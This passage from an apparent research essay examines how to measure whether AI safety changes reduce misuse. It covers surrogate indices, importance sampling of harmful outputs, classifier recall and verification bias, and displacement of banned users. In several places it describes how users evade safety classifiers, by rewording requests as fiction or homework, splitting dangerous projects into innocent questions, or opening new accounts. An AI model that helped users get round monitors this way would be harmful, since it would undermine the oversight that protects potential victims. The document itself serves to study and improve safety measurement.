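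Liu and colleagues' procedure for choosing between estimators doesn't solve this either. It worked well in the HIV trial, where it gave the surrogate-based estimate a weight of only 8% and estimated an effect of 59.6. The procedure is meant to protect against bad surrogates, but in the company's trial it would nearly always choose the surrogate index. The benchmark there is so imprecise that the two estimates would have to differ by more than about 5.4 per 100,000, which is more than the entire harm rate, for the procedure to reject the index. With the hundreds of cases from a staggered rollout, that threshold would drop to about 0.4, and the company could find out whether its index had been right.

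### Rare outputs and rare harms

Researchers can measure some rare events in AI systems without waiting for them to happen. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 dangerous queries to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer.

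Drawing so many samples is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, the approach that Dorman and colleagues apply to a story-writing model. They adjust the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They sample from that version, have a classifier judge each answer, and weight the answer by how much likelier or less likely the original model was to produce it. With p for the original model's probability of an answer, q for the unsafe version's, and h = 1 for a harmful answer, the quantity they estimate is

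P(harmful answer) = E_q[ (p / q) × h ]

An answer that is a thousand times more likely under the unsafe version than under the version being tested gets a weight of 1/1000. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

A company could use this to measure precisely how much a safety change reduces harmful answers to a fixed set of queries, but the effect on misuse also depends on what people do next. Suppose the change lowers the chance of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.1% per attempt, and that attempts are independent. Someone who asks once is then a tenth as likely to get the answer, but someone who asks a thousand times, who was almost certain to get it before, still has a 63% chance. Rewording matters too, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent changes of phrasing could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.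 A person who gets the answer may still fail to use it.

Importance sampling can't be extended from the model to its users. It works because a computer can calculate the probability of any answer under both versions of the model, which gives the exact weight. A company can recruit people to play attackers, who will produce plenty of simulated harm, but nobody can calculate how much more likely a recruit is to attack than an ordinary user. Without that ratio, the company can't convert the recruits' behavior into a rate for the 10 million real accounts.

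## Does the safety change alter what is flagged and recorded?

All five answers rely on a flag, or a confirmed case of serious misuse, meaning the same thing with and without the safety change. This is most obvious for the surrogate index, which needs comparability to apply harm rates from the logs to flags in the trial. But it is also true for a company that counts harm directly, because the company can only compare the cases its investigators find, and a safeguard can change how many they find without changing how many occur.

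### The same misuse with fewer flags

A classifier's recall is the share of truly violating accounts that it flags. Suppose 2.5% of accounts break the company's rules in both arms of the trial, and ignore false flags for now. Without the change, recall is 80%, so the classifier flags 2.0% of accounts. With the change, the model refuses more often, and users learn to present their requests as fiction or homework. The classifier recognizes fewer of these reworded requests, so recall drops to 56% and the flag rate to 1.4%. These flag rates match the company's trial results, but in this example the share of accounts breaking the rules is still 2.5%.

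Recall can also drop when users behave just as before. Many classifiers read both the user's request and the model's response, but when the model refuses, only the request contains evidence of misuse. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes an open classifier from the AI company Reflection. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, it caught 93.2% of harmful responses but only 78.6% of harmful requests. Suppose a company's classifier did equally well on real attempts at misuse. It would flag at least 93.2% of attempts while the model complied, and 78.6% once the model refused them all. Flags would fall by about 16% or more with the same number of people trying. The model would be giving fewer harmful answers, which is a real improvement, but the drop in flags would also look like a drop in attempts.

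A drop in false flags can also make misuse appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose that in both arms only 0.5% of accounts break the rules and recall is 80%. If the change cut the share of harmless accounts flagged from 1.6% to 1.0%, the overall flag rate would again fall from 2.0% to 1.4%. This could happen if the model stopped giving the long answers to innocent questions about poisons that the classifier used to mistake for instructions.

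One formula covers all these cases. For accounts with change status w, let θ_w be the share that truly break the rules, r_w the recall, and f_w the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless accounts that the classifier flags. Then

P(S = 1 | W = w) = r_w θ_w + f_w (1 − θ_w)

If r and f are the same in both arms, subtracting one arm from the other gives

difference in flag rates = (r − f) × (θ₁ − θ₀)

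A classifier that has the same error rates in both arms therefore makes the effect look smaller, in percentage points, but can't create a false effect or reverse a real one as long as r is larger than f. If the error rates differ between the arms, either can happen.

### Random, blinded review in both arms

Solving the formula for θ_w gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

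θ_w = [P(S = 1 | W = w) − f_w] / (r_w − f_w)

The company needs separate values of r and f for each arm. If it measured recall once, before the change, and used 80% for both arms, it would estimate that 1.4 / 0.80 = 1.75% of accounts with the change break the rules, compared with 2.5% of the others. The false 30% fall would remain after the correction. With the correct recall of 56%, the estimate for accounts with the change is also 2.5%.

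To learn the error rates, reviewers have to rate both flagged and unflagged accounts from each arm. Reviewing only flagged accounts shows how many flags are false, but not how much misuse the classifier misses. In the 2.5% case, suppose reviewers rate all 1,700 flagged accounts in the trial and a random 10,000 unflagged accounts from each arm. Among the unflagged accounts, they would find about 51 that break the rules without the change and 112 with it. Scaling these counts up to all unflagged accounts and adding the misuse found among flagged accounts gives a misuse rate of 2.5% in both arms. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.3 percentage points either side of zero, which rules out a real fall of 0.6 points.

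The reviewers shouldn't know which arm an account is in or whether the classifier flagged it, since either could influence their judgment. Hiding the arm is difficult when the safeguard changes how the model replies, so reviewers could rate the user's messages alone before reading the replies. Reviewers may also miss a disguised request that the classifier missed, so it helps to show them the account's whole history, where the user may have asked for the same thing more bluntly.

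Even experts disagree about what counts as a violation. When OpenAI had clinicians judge model responses in serious mental health situations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician erred independently, and equally often in both directions, those rates would mean each was wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. Agreement should be much higher on a random sample of accounts, because most are plainly harmless, but borderline accounts often decide the result.

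Language models could do much of the reviewing, but they can miss a lot. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) tested a model with 120 billion parameters on 898 conversations between software developers that people had already labeled. The model correctly labeled all 696 non-toxic conversations but only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Comparing one model's labels with another's isn't a reliable check. Two smaller models disagreed on 87 conversations, but those included only about 5% of the first model's errors. A validator trained on human labels found 69% of the errors while sending 80 conversations to human reviewers.

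Random review works for ordinary rule-breaking because such rule-breaking is common. Serious misuse is so rare that we would expect less than one case among the 20,000 unflagged accounts in the example. By reviewing those accounts, reviewers could correct the flags but would learn almost nothing about whether the records of harm are complete.

### Harm found only where someone looked

Medical researchers call it verification bias when patients who test positive get a definitive examination and most others don't. An AI company has the same problem if its investigators mostly look at flagged accounts. The recorded harm then depends on which accounts were flagged as well as on what users did.

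The logs in the example contain 294 cases of serious misuse among flagged accounts and 98 among unflagged ones. Suppose investigators find every case in flagged accounts but only a tenth of those in unflagged accounts. The true number among unflagged accounts is then 980, or 10 per 100,000 instead of 1. Recalculating the surrogate index gives

Without the change: 0.020 × 150 + 0.980 × 10 = 12.80

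With the change: 0.014 × 150 + 0.986 × 10 = 11.96

The estimated fall is 0.84 cases per 100,000, close to the original 0.89, but it has shrunk from 22% of all serious misuse to under 7%. The company would therefore know roughly how many cases the change prevents but badly misjudge how much serious misuse remains.

That calculation assumes surrogacy still holds. The error is worse if the change makes misuse harder to detect. Suppose the change prevents no harm, but 30% of the harmful accounts that would have been flagged no longer are. Investigators still find a tenth of the cases in unflagged accounts.

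| Cases per 100,000 accounts | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| In flagged accounts | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| In unflagged accounts | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| All cases | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Cases investigators find | 3.98 | 3.17 |

Recorded harm falls by 20% although actual harm is the same. The staggered rollout described earlier, which has hundreds of cases and random assignment, would have about a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but investigators may still be more likely to catch misuse in one group than in the other.

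Public documents suggest that AI companies find misuse unevenly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists two ways that violations come to light, proactive detection and user reports. Anthropic describes the case studies in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as its most notable and novel discoveries rather than typical misuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) summarizes the company's filing to go public, which estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic cautions that this estimate may change as better monitoring uncovers activity it had missed.

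Detection can also be missing entirely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic did not run blocking classifiers on its human feedback platforms until April 2026, so those classifiers could not flag any chats there before then.

A company can reduce verification bias by counting only cases reported by outsiders, such as victims, police or other companies. It would learn of those cases whether or not the classifier had flagged the account. But counting fewer cases makes the estimate less precise. If only a fifth of cases were reported this way, the staggered rollout's chance of detecting a 22.5% fall would drop from 89% to about 30%.

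The company can also audit unflagged accounts at random. Among 100,000 of them, it should find about one case of serious misuse if its records are complete and about ten if it has been missing nine tenths of the harm. An audit of that size would expose a gap that large, but it couldn't reliably compare the trial's arms, because even a true difference of five cases against ten would be hard to distinguish from chance. It would also miss harm that leaves no trace in the conversations, such as an attack that a user planned with the model and carried out elsewhere.

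### Prevalence estimates that don't depend on enforcement

Social media companies face the same difficulty when they track how much harmful content their users see. If a company tightens its enforcement threshold, removals rise even when the amount of harmful content stays the same. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy, separately from enforcement.

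Each day, the system draws a random sample of content. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the company's enforcement models, so the sample contains more harmful items than a plain random one. The constant ensures that even items with a very low score have some chance of selection. A language model then reads each sampled item, together with a written policy, and decides whether it breaks the rules. Let Y be that label, and s the score plus the constant. The number of views cancels out of the calculation, leaving

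estimated prevalence = Σ (Y / s) / Σ (1 / s)

where both sums run over the sample. An item with s = 0.5 is twenty times as likely to enter the sample as an equally viewed item with s = 0.025, but it counts for only one twentieth as much. The oversampling saves labeling effort without inflating the estimate.

This formula doesn't use enforcement thresholds, so prevalence estimates stay comparable over time when the company changes them. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a severe loss of accuracy in the risk score widened the confidence interval by 63% but moved the estimate by less than 0.3%. In production, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence.

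An AI company could sample conversations in the same way. Pinterest uses a single sample to produce separate estimates for countries and for parts of its site, and the company could do the same for the two arms of a trial. Changes in how the enforcement classifier behaves would then not affect the estimate for either arm.

The estimate would still depend on the language model that assigns the labels. For rare violations, false positives are the main problem. If 0.1% of views truly violate a policy and the model wrongly marks another 0.1%, the measured prevalence is nearly double the true one, whereas missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers. Its rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For serious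 misuse at 4 cases per 100,000 accounts, the threshold would be four false positives per million accounts. The method therefore suits the common kinds of misuse that flags record, but an investigator would need to confirm any label of serious misuse.

Dobi and colleagues also mention an extension for experiments, which uses the labeled sample to learn how to convert risk scores into probabilities of harm, then applies that conversion to a much larger set of logs. In a trial of a safety change, the original problem would return if users in one arm had learned to reword their requests, because the same score would mean a higher probability of misuse in that arm. The company would have to calibrate the scores separately in each arm.

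### New classifiers and new models

If a company replaces its classifier halfway through a trial, the trial may remain valid because both arms switch at the same time, but its link to the deployment logs does not. Suppose the new classifier flags twice as many accounts in each arm, raising the flag rates to 4.0% and 2.8%, and none of the additional accounts commits serious misuse. If the analyst still uses the old figure of 150 cases per 100,000 flagged accounts, the estimated fall doubles from 0.89 to 1.79 per 100,000, even though only the meaning of a flag has changed. An alert analyst would notice the error, because the index would predict 7 cases per 100,000 without the safety change, and the company has never recorded more than about 4.

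Two classifiers with similar F1 scores can catch very different shares of harmful requests. Ovalle and colleagues compare models partly by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On harmful requests, Iris scored 88.8% and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.5%. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught only 46.6%. This is because DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising its threshold discards many true violations along with the false ones. A company that replaced Iris with DeepSeek because their F1 scores were similar could see its correct flags fall by about 40% under the same 5% limit.

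Thresholds matter just as much. With a 5% false-positive limit, if 2.5% of requests were harmful, Iris would flag nearly 7% of all requests, and about 70% of those flags would be false. A company that wanted to flag only 2% would have to raise the threshold and accept lower recall. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds using a labeled sample of their own conversations, since error rates in real use may differ from those on the benchmark.

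Recall also varies with the kind of misuse. At the same threshold, Iris caught 76.3% of harmful requests about cyberattacks but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. If a safeguard deterred people seeking help with cyberattacks but not those seeking help with chemical weapons, average recall would fall even though recall within each category stayed the same. The flags would then exaggerate the fall in misuse and mostly fail to show that the remaining misuse was of a worse kind.

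A new version of the AI model can have a similar effect, because the classifier is then applied to different responses. The usual protection is to keep one version of the classifier for measurement and run it on stored conversations from before and after any change. Pinterest runs the old and new risk scores side by side whenever it updates them, and it keeps the version of its labeling model fixed where it can. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the same idea to models. When the company introduced two new safety tests in October 2025, it also ran them on the August version of its model, using the same questions and graders for both versions.

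Rescoring old conversations doesn't recover everything, because the company may have deleted some of them and users wrote the rest in response to the safeguards of the time. Random review has to continue even after the company freezes the classifier, because the classifier gets worse as users find ways around it.

### Company figures on responses, bans and alerts

The most detailed public figures on a safety change come from OpenAI's mental health report on its October 3, 2025 update. Besides the 0.15% of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the company estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The table gives the reduction in undesired responses under three kinds of measurement. The figures for automated tests are calculated from the compliance rates OpenAI reports before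 and after the update.

| Subject | Real conversations, compared with August model | Automated tests, compared with August model | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures point in the same direction, which is good evidence that the model's responses improved, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The clinicians used an older model as their baseline, and both their evaluation and the automated tests covered difficult conversations instead of typical ones. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to measure its progress, so an automated grader could reward phrases that the model had learned from the guides.

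OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in method can noticeably change its figures. If the detection system wrongly flagged 35 of every 100,000 users, those errors would make up half of the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, but it doesn't report the rate of false positives or missed cases, either before or after the update. The figures in the table also describe responses rather than harm to users.

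Anthropic's ban figures are harder still to interpret. They come from Anthropic's report for the second half of 2024 and its three later updates.

| Period | Accounts banned | Rules the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |
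| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |

Bans rose more than sixteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The company's transparency reports don't explain the increase. The number of bans depends on how many accounts exist, how many break the rules, what the rules are and how many violations the company detects, and any of these could have changed.

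The rules clearly changed. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced tighter rules aimed at companies from countries such as China that had been reaching its services through foreign subsidiaries. But the wider rules already applied in the second half of 2025, so their wording alone can't explain the nearly eightfold rise in bans that followed, though stricter enforcement might. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic was expanding its detection systems, but doesn't link this to the number of bans. The expansion Anthropic describes in its filing took place in August and September 2026, after the 11.4 million bans.

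Successful appeals are limited evidence of false positives. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic overturned about 1,000 bans out of 35,000 appeals, or 3%. A year later, it overturned 42,000 out of 398,000, or 11%. The company may have been banning more people by mistake, or a larger share of wrongly banned people may have appealed. Either way, overturned bans were only 0.4% of all bans, so mistakes corrected on appeal explain very little of the rise.

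Anthropic's child-safety reports contain a clearer case of changed detection. In the first half of 2025, the company looked for abuse images by comparing uploads with known material. By the first half of 2026, it also had a classifier for previously unknown images, which accounted for 2,018 of its 15,079 reports. The earlier system would probably not have reported those images, so an analyst who treated reports as a measure of harm would have counted those reports as an increase in abuse.

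An outside test can measure recall directly because the testers know what they typed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, released by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in October 2026, compares ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers that August. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, using the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch. They held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects.

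Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of those 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource. The bar for showing a teenager a crisis resource is lower than the bar for alerting a parent, and one alert could cover many prompts on the same account, so dividing two by 251 does not give the system's recall.

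OpenAI disputes the findings. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company believes most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI said linking two accounts can take several hours because it has to confirm the parent's identity. Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert.

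That reply doesn't settle the matter, since "several hours" could be longer than three. The alerts on older accounts fit the institute's theory that the system relies on an account's history, but they may also have occurred because those accounts had more time to finish linking. If the institute is right, a company that ran a trial on new accounts would see few flags in either arm, and a safeguard that pushed users to open new accounts would lower recall even if the detection system stayed the same.

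*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 during the test period. The increase could mean that the model had become better at recognizing a crisis, but it could equally mean that more teenagers were using ChatGPT or that more of them were in distress. It is also compatible with the institute's finding that, after the launch, the model missed over a quarter of the referrals the institute's testers considered necessary.

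### What the companies would have to publish

A company could largely settle whether a safety change alters what is flagged by publishing the results of a random, blinded review. It would need to report the flag rate in each arm, the number of flagged and unflagged accounts reviewed, and how many of each broke the rules. Readers could then estimate recall, false positives and the true difference in misuse. To show that the records of harm were equally complete, the company would also have to report how each confirmed case was discovered, separately for accounts with and without the change.

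OpenAI would have to report its detection system's error rates for the August and October models, based on ratings of random conversations by clinicians who didn't know which model had replied. It would also need some measure of what happened to users afterwards. Resolving the dispute over parental alerts requires much less information. OpenAI presumably knows when each test account finished linking, and the institute knows when its testers sent each prompt. Comparing these times would show how many conversations took place while alerts were active.

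Anthropic would have to break down its bans by the rule broken and how it found the violation, and publish the number of active accounts in each period. It could distinguish better detection from more misuse by running its early 2025 detection system on a random sample of 2026 conversations. If the old system flagged about the same share of conversations as it had a year earlier, most of the rise in bans would probably be due to growth in active accounts, wider rules or better detection.

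Reflection has publicly released the Iris classifier, so outside researchers could test it on pairs of direct and reworded requests for the same information. No published result yet shows how far its recall drops when users adapt.

Pinterest keeps its absolute levels of harmful content confidential, but it could let outsiders check a claimed improvement without revealing them. If the labeling errors stay constant, the misclassification formula implies

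true percentage change = measured percentage change / (1 − share)

where "share" is the labeler's false-positive rate divided by the measured prevalence before the change. If that ratio were one half, a measured fall of 20% would mean a true fall of 40%. An AI company that considered its misuse rates too sensitive to publish could release the same ratio for each arm of its trial.

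## Do the few who do serious harm respond like the many who are flagged?

Most people whose accounts are flagged may be curious or careless, while a small minority does nearly all the harm. A trial that counts flags measures the average response of everyone flagged, which mostly reflects the larger group, even if the safety change doesn't affect the classifier or the records of harm.

### Casual and determined users

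Suppose that 2.0% of all accounts are flagged without the change. Casual users make up 1.8 percentage points of this and do serious harm at a rate of 10 per 100,000, while determined users make up the other 0.2 points and do it at a rate of 1,410 per 100,000. The average across both groups is 150 per 100,000, which matches the company's logs. The change leads a third of these casual users to stop drawing flags and do serious harm only as often as other unflagged users, but it has no effect on the determined users.

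| Per 100,000 accounts | Accounts without the change | Harm cases | Accounts with the change | Harm cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, casual | 1,800 | 0.18 | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| Flagged, determined | 200 | 2.82 | 200 | 2.82 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 0.98 | 98,600 | 0.99 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.98 | 100,000 | 3.93 |

Flags fall from 2.0% to 1.4%, as in the company's trial, but harm falls by only 0.05 cases per 100,000, or about 1%. The surrogate index gives a fall of 0.89 because it treats the accounts that lost their flags as an average mix of both groups, when they were all casual.

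The index can also miss a large benefit, as in the earlier example of an identity check. If the change instead deterred half of the determined users and no casual ones, harm would fall by 1.41 per 100,000, or 35%. The flag rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.9%, a drop that a trial with 50,000 accounts per arm could easily fail to detect. With this mixture of users, a fall of 0.6 points in the flag rate could accompany a fall in harm of anywhere from 1% to 72%, depending on which users stopped being flagged.

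The second answer can correct this error by using newer logs to estimate a separate harm rate for accounts with the change. Flagged accounts with the change would do harm at 210 per 100,000, because the group would include fewer casual users. But the correction works only if the company did not favor determined users over casual ones when it chose who got the change.

### Recording the severity and repetition of flags

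The index gives the right answer if the data also show which flagged accounts are determined. Suppose every determined account receives a severe flag, such as one for building working malware, and casual accounts receive only mild ones. The index then uses three harm rates: 1 per 100,000 for unflagged accounts, 10 for mildly flagged ones and 1,410 for severely flagged ones. The logs contain enough cases to estimate these rates, since about 276 of the 294 cases among flagged accounts would come from the severe group. In the trial, only mild flags become less common, so the estimated fall in harm is 0.05, which is correct.

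However, this estimate is less precise, because each arm of the trial would contain only about 100 severely flagged accounts. Chance differences between such small groups raise the standard error from 0.13 to 0.40, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.83 to a rise of 0.73. The company could barely rule out the original estimate of 0.89, but it couldn't tell whether the change helps. To reliably detect a 22.5% fall in severely flagged accounts, it would need about 140,000 accounts per arm, a fiftieth of what a direct count of the harm requires.

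Real severity scores contain errors, and even modest error rates remove most of the improvement they offer. Suppose 80% of determined accounts and 10% of casual ones receive a severe flag. Casual accounts outnumber determined ones nine to one, so they make up more than half of the severely flagged group. When the change deters a third of the casual accounts, severe flags also fall, and the index gives an estimated fall in harm of 0.63. Adding a second, independent signal with the same error rates, such as flags in several different weeks, lowers the estimate to 0.41, which is still nearly eight times the true fall.

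Severity scores can't separate the groups if determined users split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions and draw the same mild flags as everyone else. They also don't help with the quarter of cases that come from unflagged accounts.

The change can also distort the severity scores. If it makes the model refuse earlier, a determined user's conversation may end before it becomes explicit enough for a severe flag, and the index would then classify that user as casual. Severity scores from before the trial are a safer way to divide accounts into groups, because the change can't affect them.

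### Warnings on Twitter and on a decoy website

Some of the best evidence on how repeat offenders respond comes from a randomized test on Twitter. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) studied a prompt that appeared when someone was about to post a reply that a classifier judged offensive. The prompt asked the user to review the reply and offered buttons to edit, delete or post it. The six-week test included 219,052 users, each randomly assigned to the prompted group or a control group the first time they wrote such a reply. The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, though part of the difference may come from edits that hid swear words from the classifier.

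About 63% of users wrote only one reply that qualified for a prompt, while 8% wrote five or more. Both groups canceled 11% of their replies at the first prompt. This is evidence that habitual offenders also respond to a measure that works on occasional ones. But with each further prompt, users became more likely to post their replies unchanged.

The number of users who carried on shows a similar decline. The share who wrote a second qualifying reply was 4.3% lower in the prompted group than in the control group. Among those who wrote a second, the share who went on to a third was 4.1% lower. The differences at the next two steps were 3.5% and 1.6%, though the last could be due to chance. The difference may have shrunk because users grew used to the prompts, or because those who kept posting were harder to influence from the start. We can't tell which from the counts, because users who reach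 a fifth offensive reply are no longer a random group.

Warnings can also discourage people from behavior closer to a crime. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) built a real men's fitness website and placed a fake advertisement on it, offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. They randomly assigned the 528 people who clicked on the advertisement to go straight to the fake site or to first see a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

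| Group | People | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 60% |
| Text warning | 177 | 43% |
| Text warning with animation | 249 | 38% |

An earlier trial on the same website used an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography as bait. About 73% of people who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with about 50% of those who saw a warning about police monitoring or criminal law.

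The participants did not know anyone was watching them, so they probably behaved as they normally would. But the researchers knew nothing about individual participants except their IP addresses, and they deleted repeat visits from the same address. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of evaluated programs, rates the warnings as effective and notes that neither trial analyzed subgroups.

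These results therefore don't show whether the warnings deterred anyone determined to offend. If only 3 in every 100 people who clicked were determined to offend, the text warning could have lowered the entry rate from 60% to 43% by deterring 17 of the other 97 and none of the 3. The researchers also didn't observe whether the people who turned back went to a different site.

A larger project in the UK had a similar problem. The pornography site Pornhub showed a warning, later joined by a chatbot, to users who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity that took part, reports that one warning was enough to stop such searches in 82% of the sessions that triggered it. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) also found that these searches declined over time, but it had no data from before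 the warnings began and no randomized control group. It also counted browser sessions instead of people, so a user who returned on another device would have looked like someone who had stopped.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Average results can also hide what happens to a small group of chatbot users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (2025) combined platform records with a randomized trial. They studied affective use, meaning conversations in which people seek or express emotion.

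The first part of OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to analyze more than 3 million conversations. It focused on about 6,000 English-speaking heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Signs of affective use appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few users they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The paper warns that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in platform averages.

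ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so the 6,000 heavy users were about 1.5 in every 100,000. Selecting them deliberately let the researchers study a group that a random sample of a few thousand people would almost certainly have missed. The records could show how concentrated affective use was, but not whether ChatGPT caused it. Apart from answers to a voluntary survey, they also had no information about what happened to users off the platform.

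The second part could test causes because it randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice personalities, and to one of three kinds of daily task, for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. This was enough to compare average loneliness, socializing and emotional dependence between the conditions, but not to study a rare harm. At 4 cases per 100,000, we would expect 0.04 cases among 981 people. Even the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most were only about 11 people per condition. These participants became more dependent and socialized less, but the researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT, so heavy use may have been a cause or a symptom.

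The two parts also gave different results for voice. In the platform data, most signs of affective use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. When the researchers assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more of these signs. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations choose voice. That would be a selection effect like the one in the invented example, where risky accounts were more likely to get the safeguard.

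None of these studies measured how people intent on grave harm respond to a safeguard. The Twitter test gives some reason to think that habitual offenders initially react to a new measure, but it concerned insults. A company therefore has little basis for assuming either that determined users respond like casual ones or that they don't respond at all.

### Displacement to other accounts and models

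A determined user who runs into a safeguard can open a new account, switch to another company's model, or download a model and run it privately. Criminologists call this displacement. Displacement makes a safeguard's effect harder to define and to measure.

If blocked users move to unprotected accounts, the harm done from one account also depends on which other accounts have the change. Statisticians call this interference. Account i then has more than two potential outcomes. It has one, written Yᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ), for every possible assignment of the change across all n accounts, so its harm "without the change" no longer has a single value.

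Suppose a company gives the change to a random half of its 10 million accounts. Without the change, each half would produce 200 cases of serious misuse. In the protected half, the change blocks the people behind 80 of these cases. Half of these people give up, a quarter succeed from an unprotected account, and a quarter succeed with another company's model or a downloaded one. Once every account has the change, those who would have used an unprotected account go to other models instead.

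| Comparison | Cases without the change | Cases with the change | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two halves during the trial | 220 | 120 | 45% |
| On the platform, if every account has the change | 400 | 240 | 40% |
| In the world, if every account has the change | 400 | 320 | 20% |

The trial exaggerates the effect on the platform because displaced users add cases to the unprotected half. The effect on the platform, in turn, is twice the effect in the world. If q is the share of the blocked harm that happens elsewhere, then

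fall in the world = fall on the platform × (1 − q)

Here q is one half. It would be lower if the other models were less capable and some displaced users failed. The company's logs contain no information about q, because they record only what happens on its own service. A company that wants to know whether its product contributes to harm may care most about the platform figure, but potential victims and governments care about the world figure.

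If someone in the protected half opens a new account after the trial begins, an analyst who follows only the original accounts will count them as deterred, even if they go on to do harm.

A ban that appears successful may not end someone's use of a service. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for breaking its usage policy. In February 2026, that user carried out a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (DW, 2026). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had a system for identifying repeat violators who try to create new accounts, but discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. One case can't show how often this happens.

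Binghamton University (2021) describes a study that matched social media accounts across platforms and found that people banned from Reddit or Twitter joined less strictly moderated platforms, such as Gab and Parler. People also respond differently to bans. *Social Media Moderation and Content Generation* (2026) finds that users who had earned badges or recommendations from a platform posted less inappropriate content after a ban. People who open an account only to misuse it have no badges or recommendations to protect.

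### Adaptation to a permanent change

How much a short trial misses depends on how quickly users find ways around the safeguard. Suppose a change initially halves the harm done by determined users, but each week a tenth of the people it still stops find a workaround. After t weeks, the reduction is 50% × 0.9ᵗ. It is still 41% after two weeks, when a trial might end, but only 3% after half a year.

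Short trials also test something different from what the company plans to do. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, distinguish the lasting effect of a brief treatment from the effect of a treatment that stays in place. For a permanent safeguard, the effect at time T is

E[Y_T(1, 1, …, 1) − Y_T(0, 0, …, 0)]

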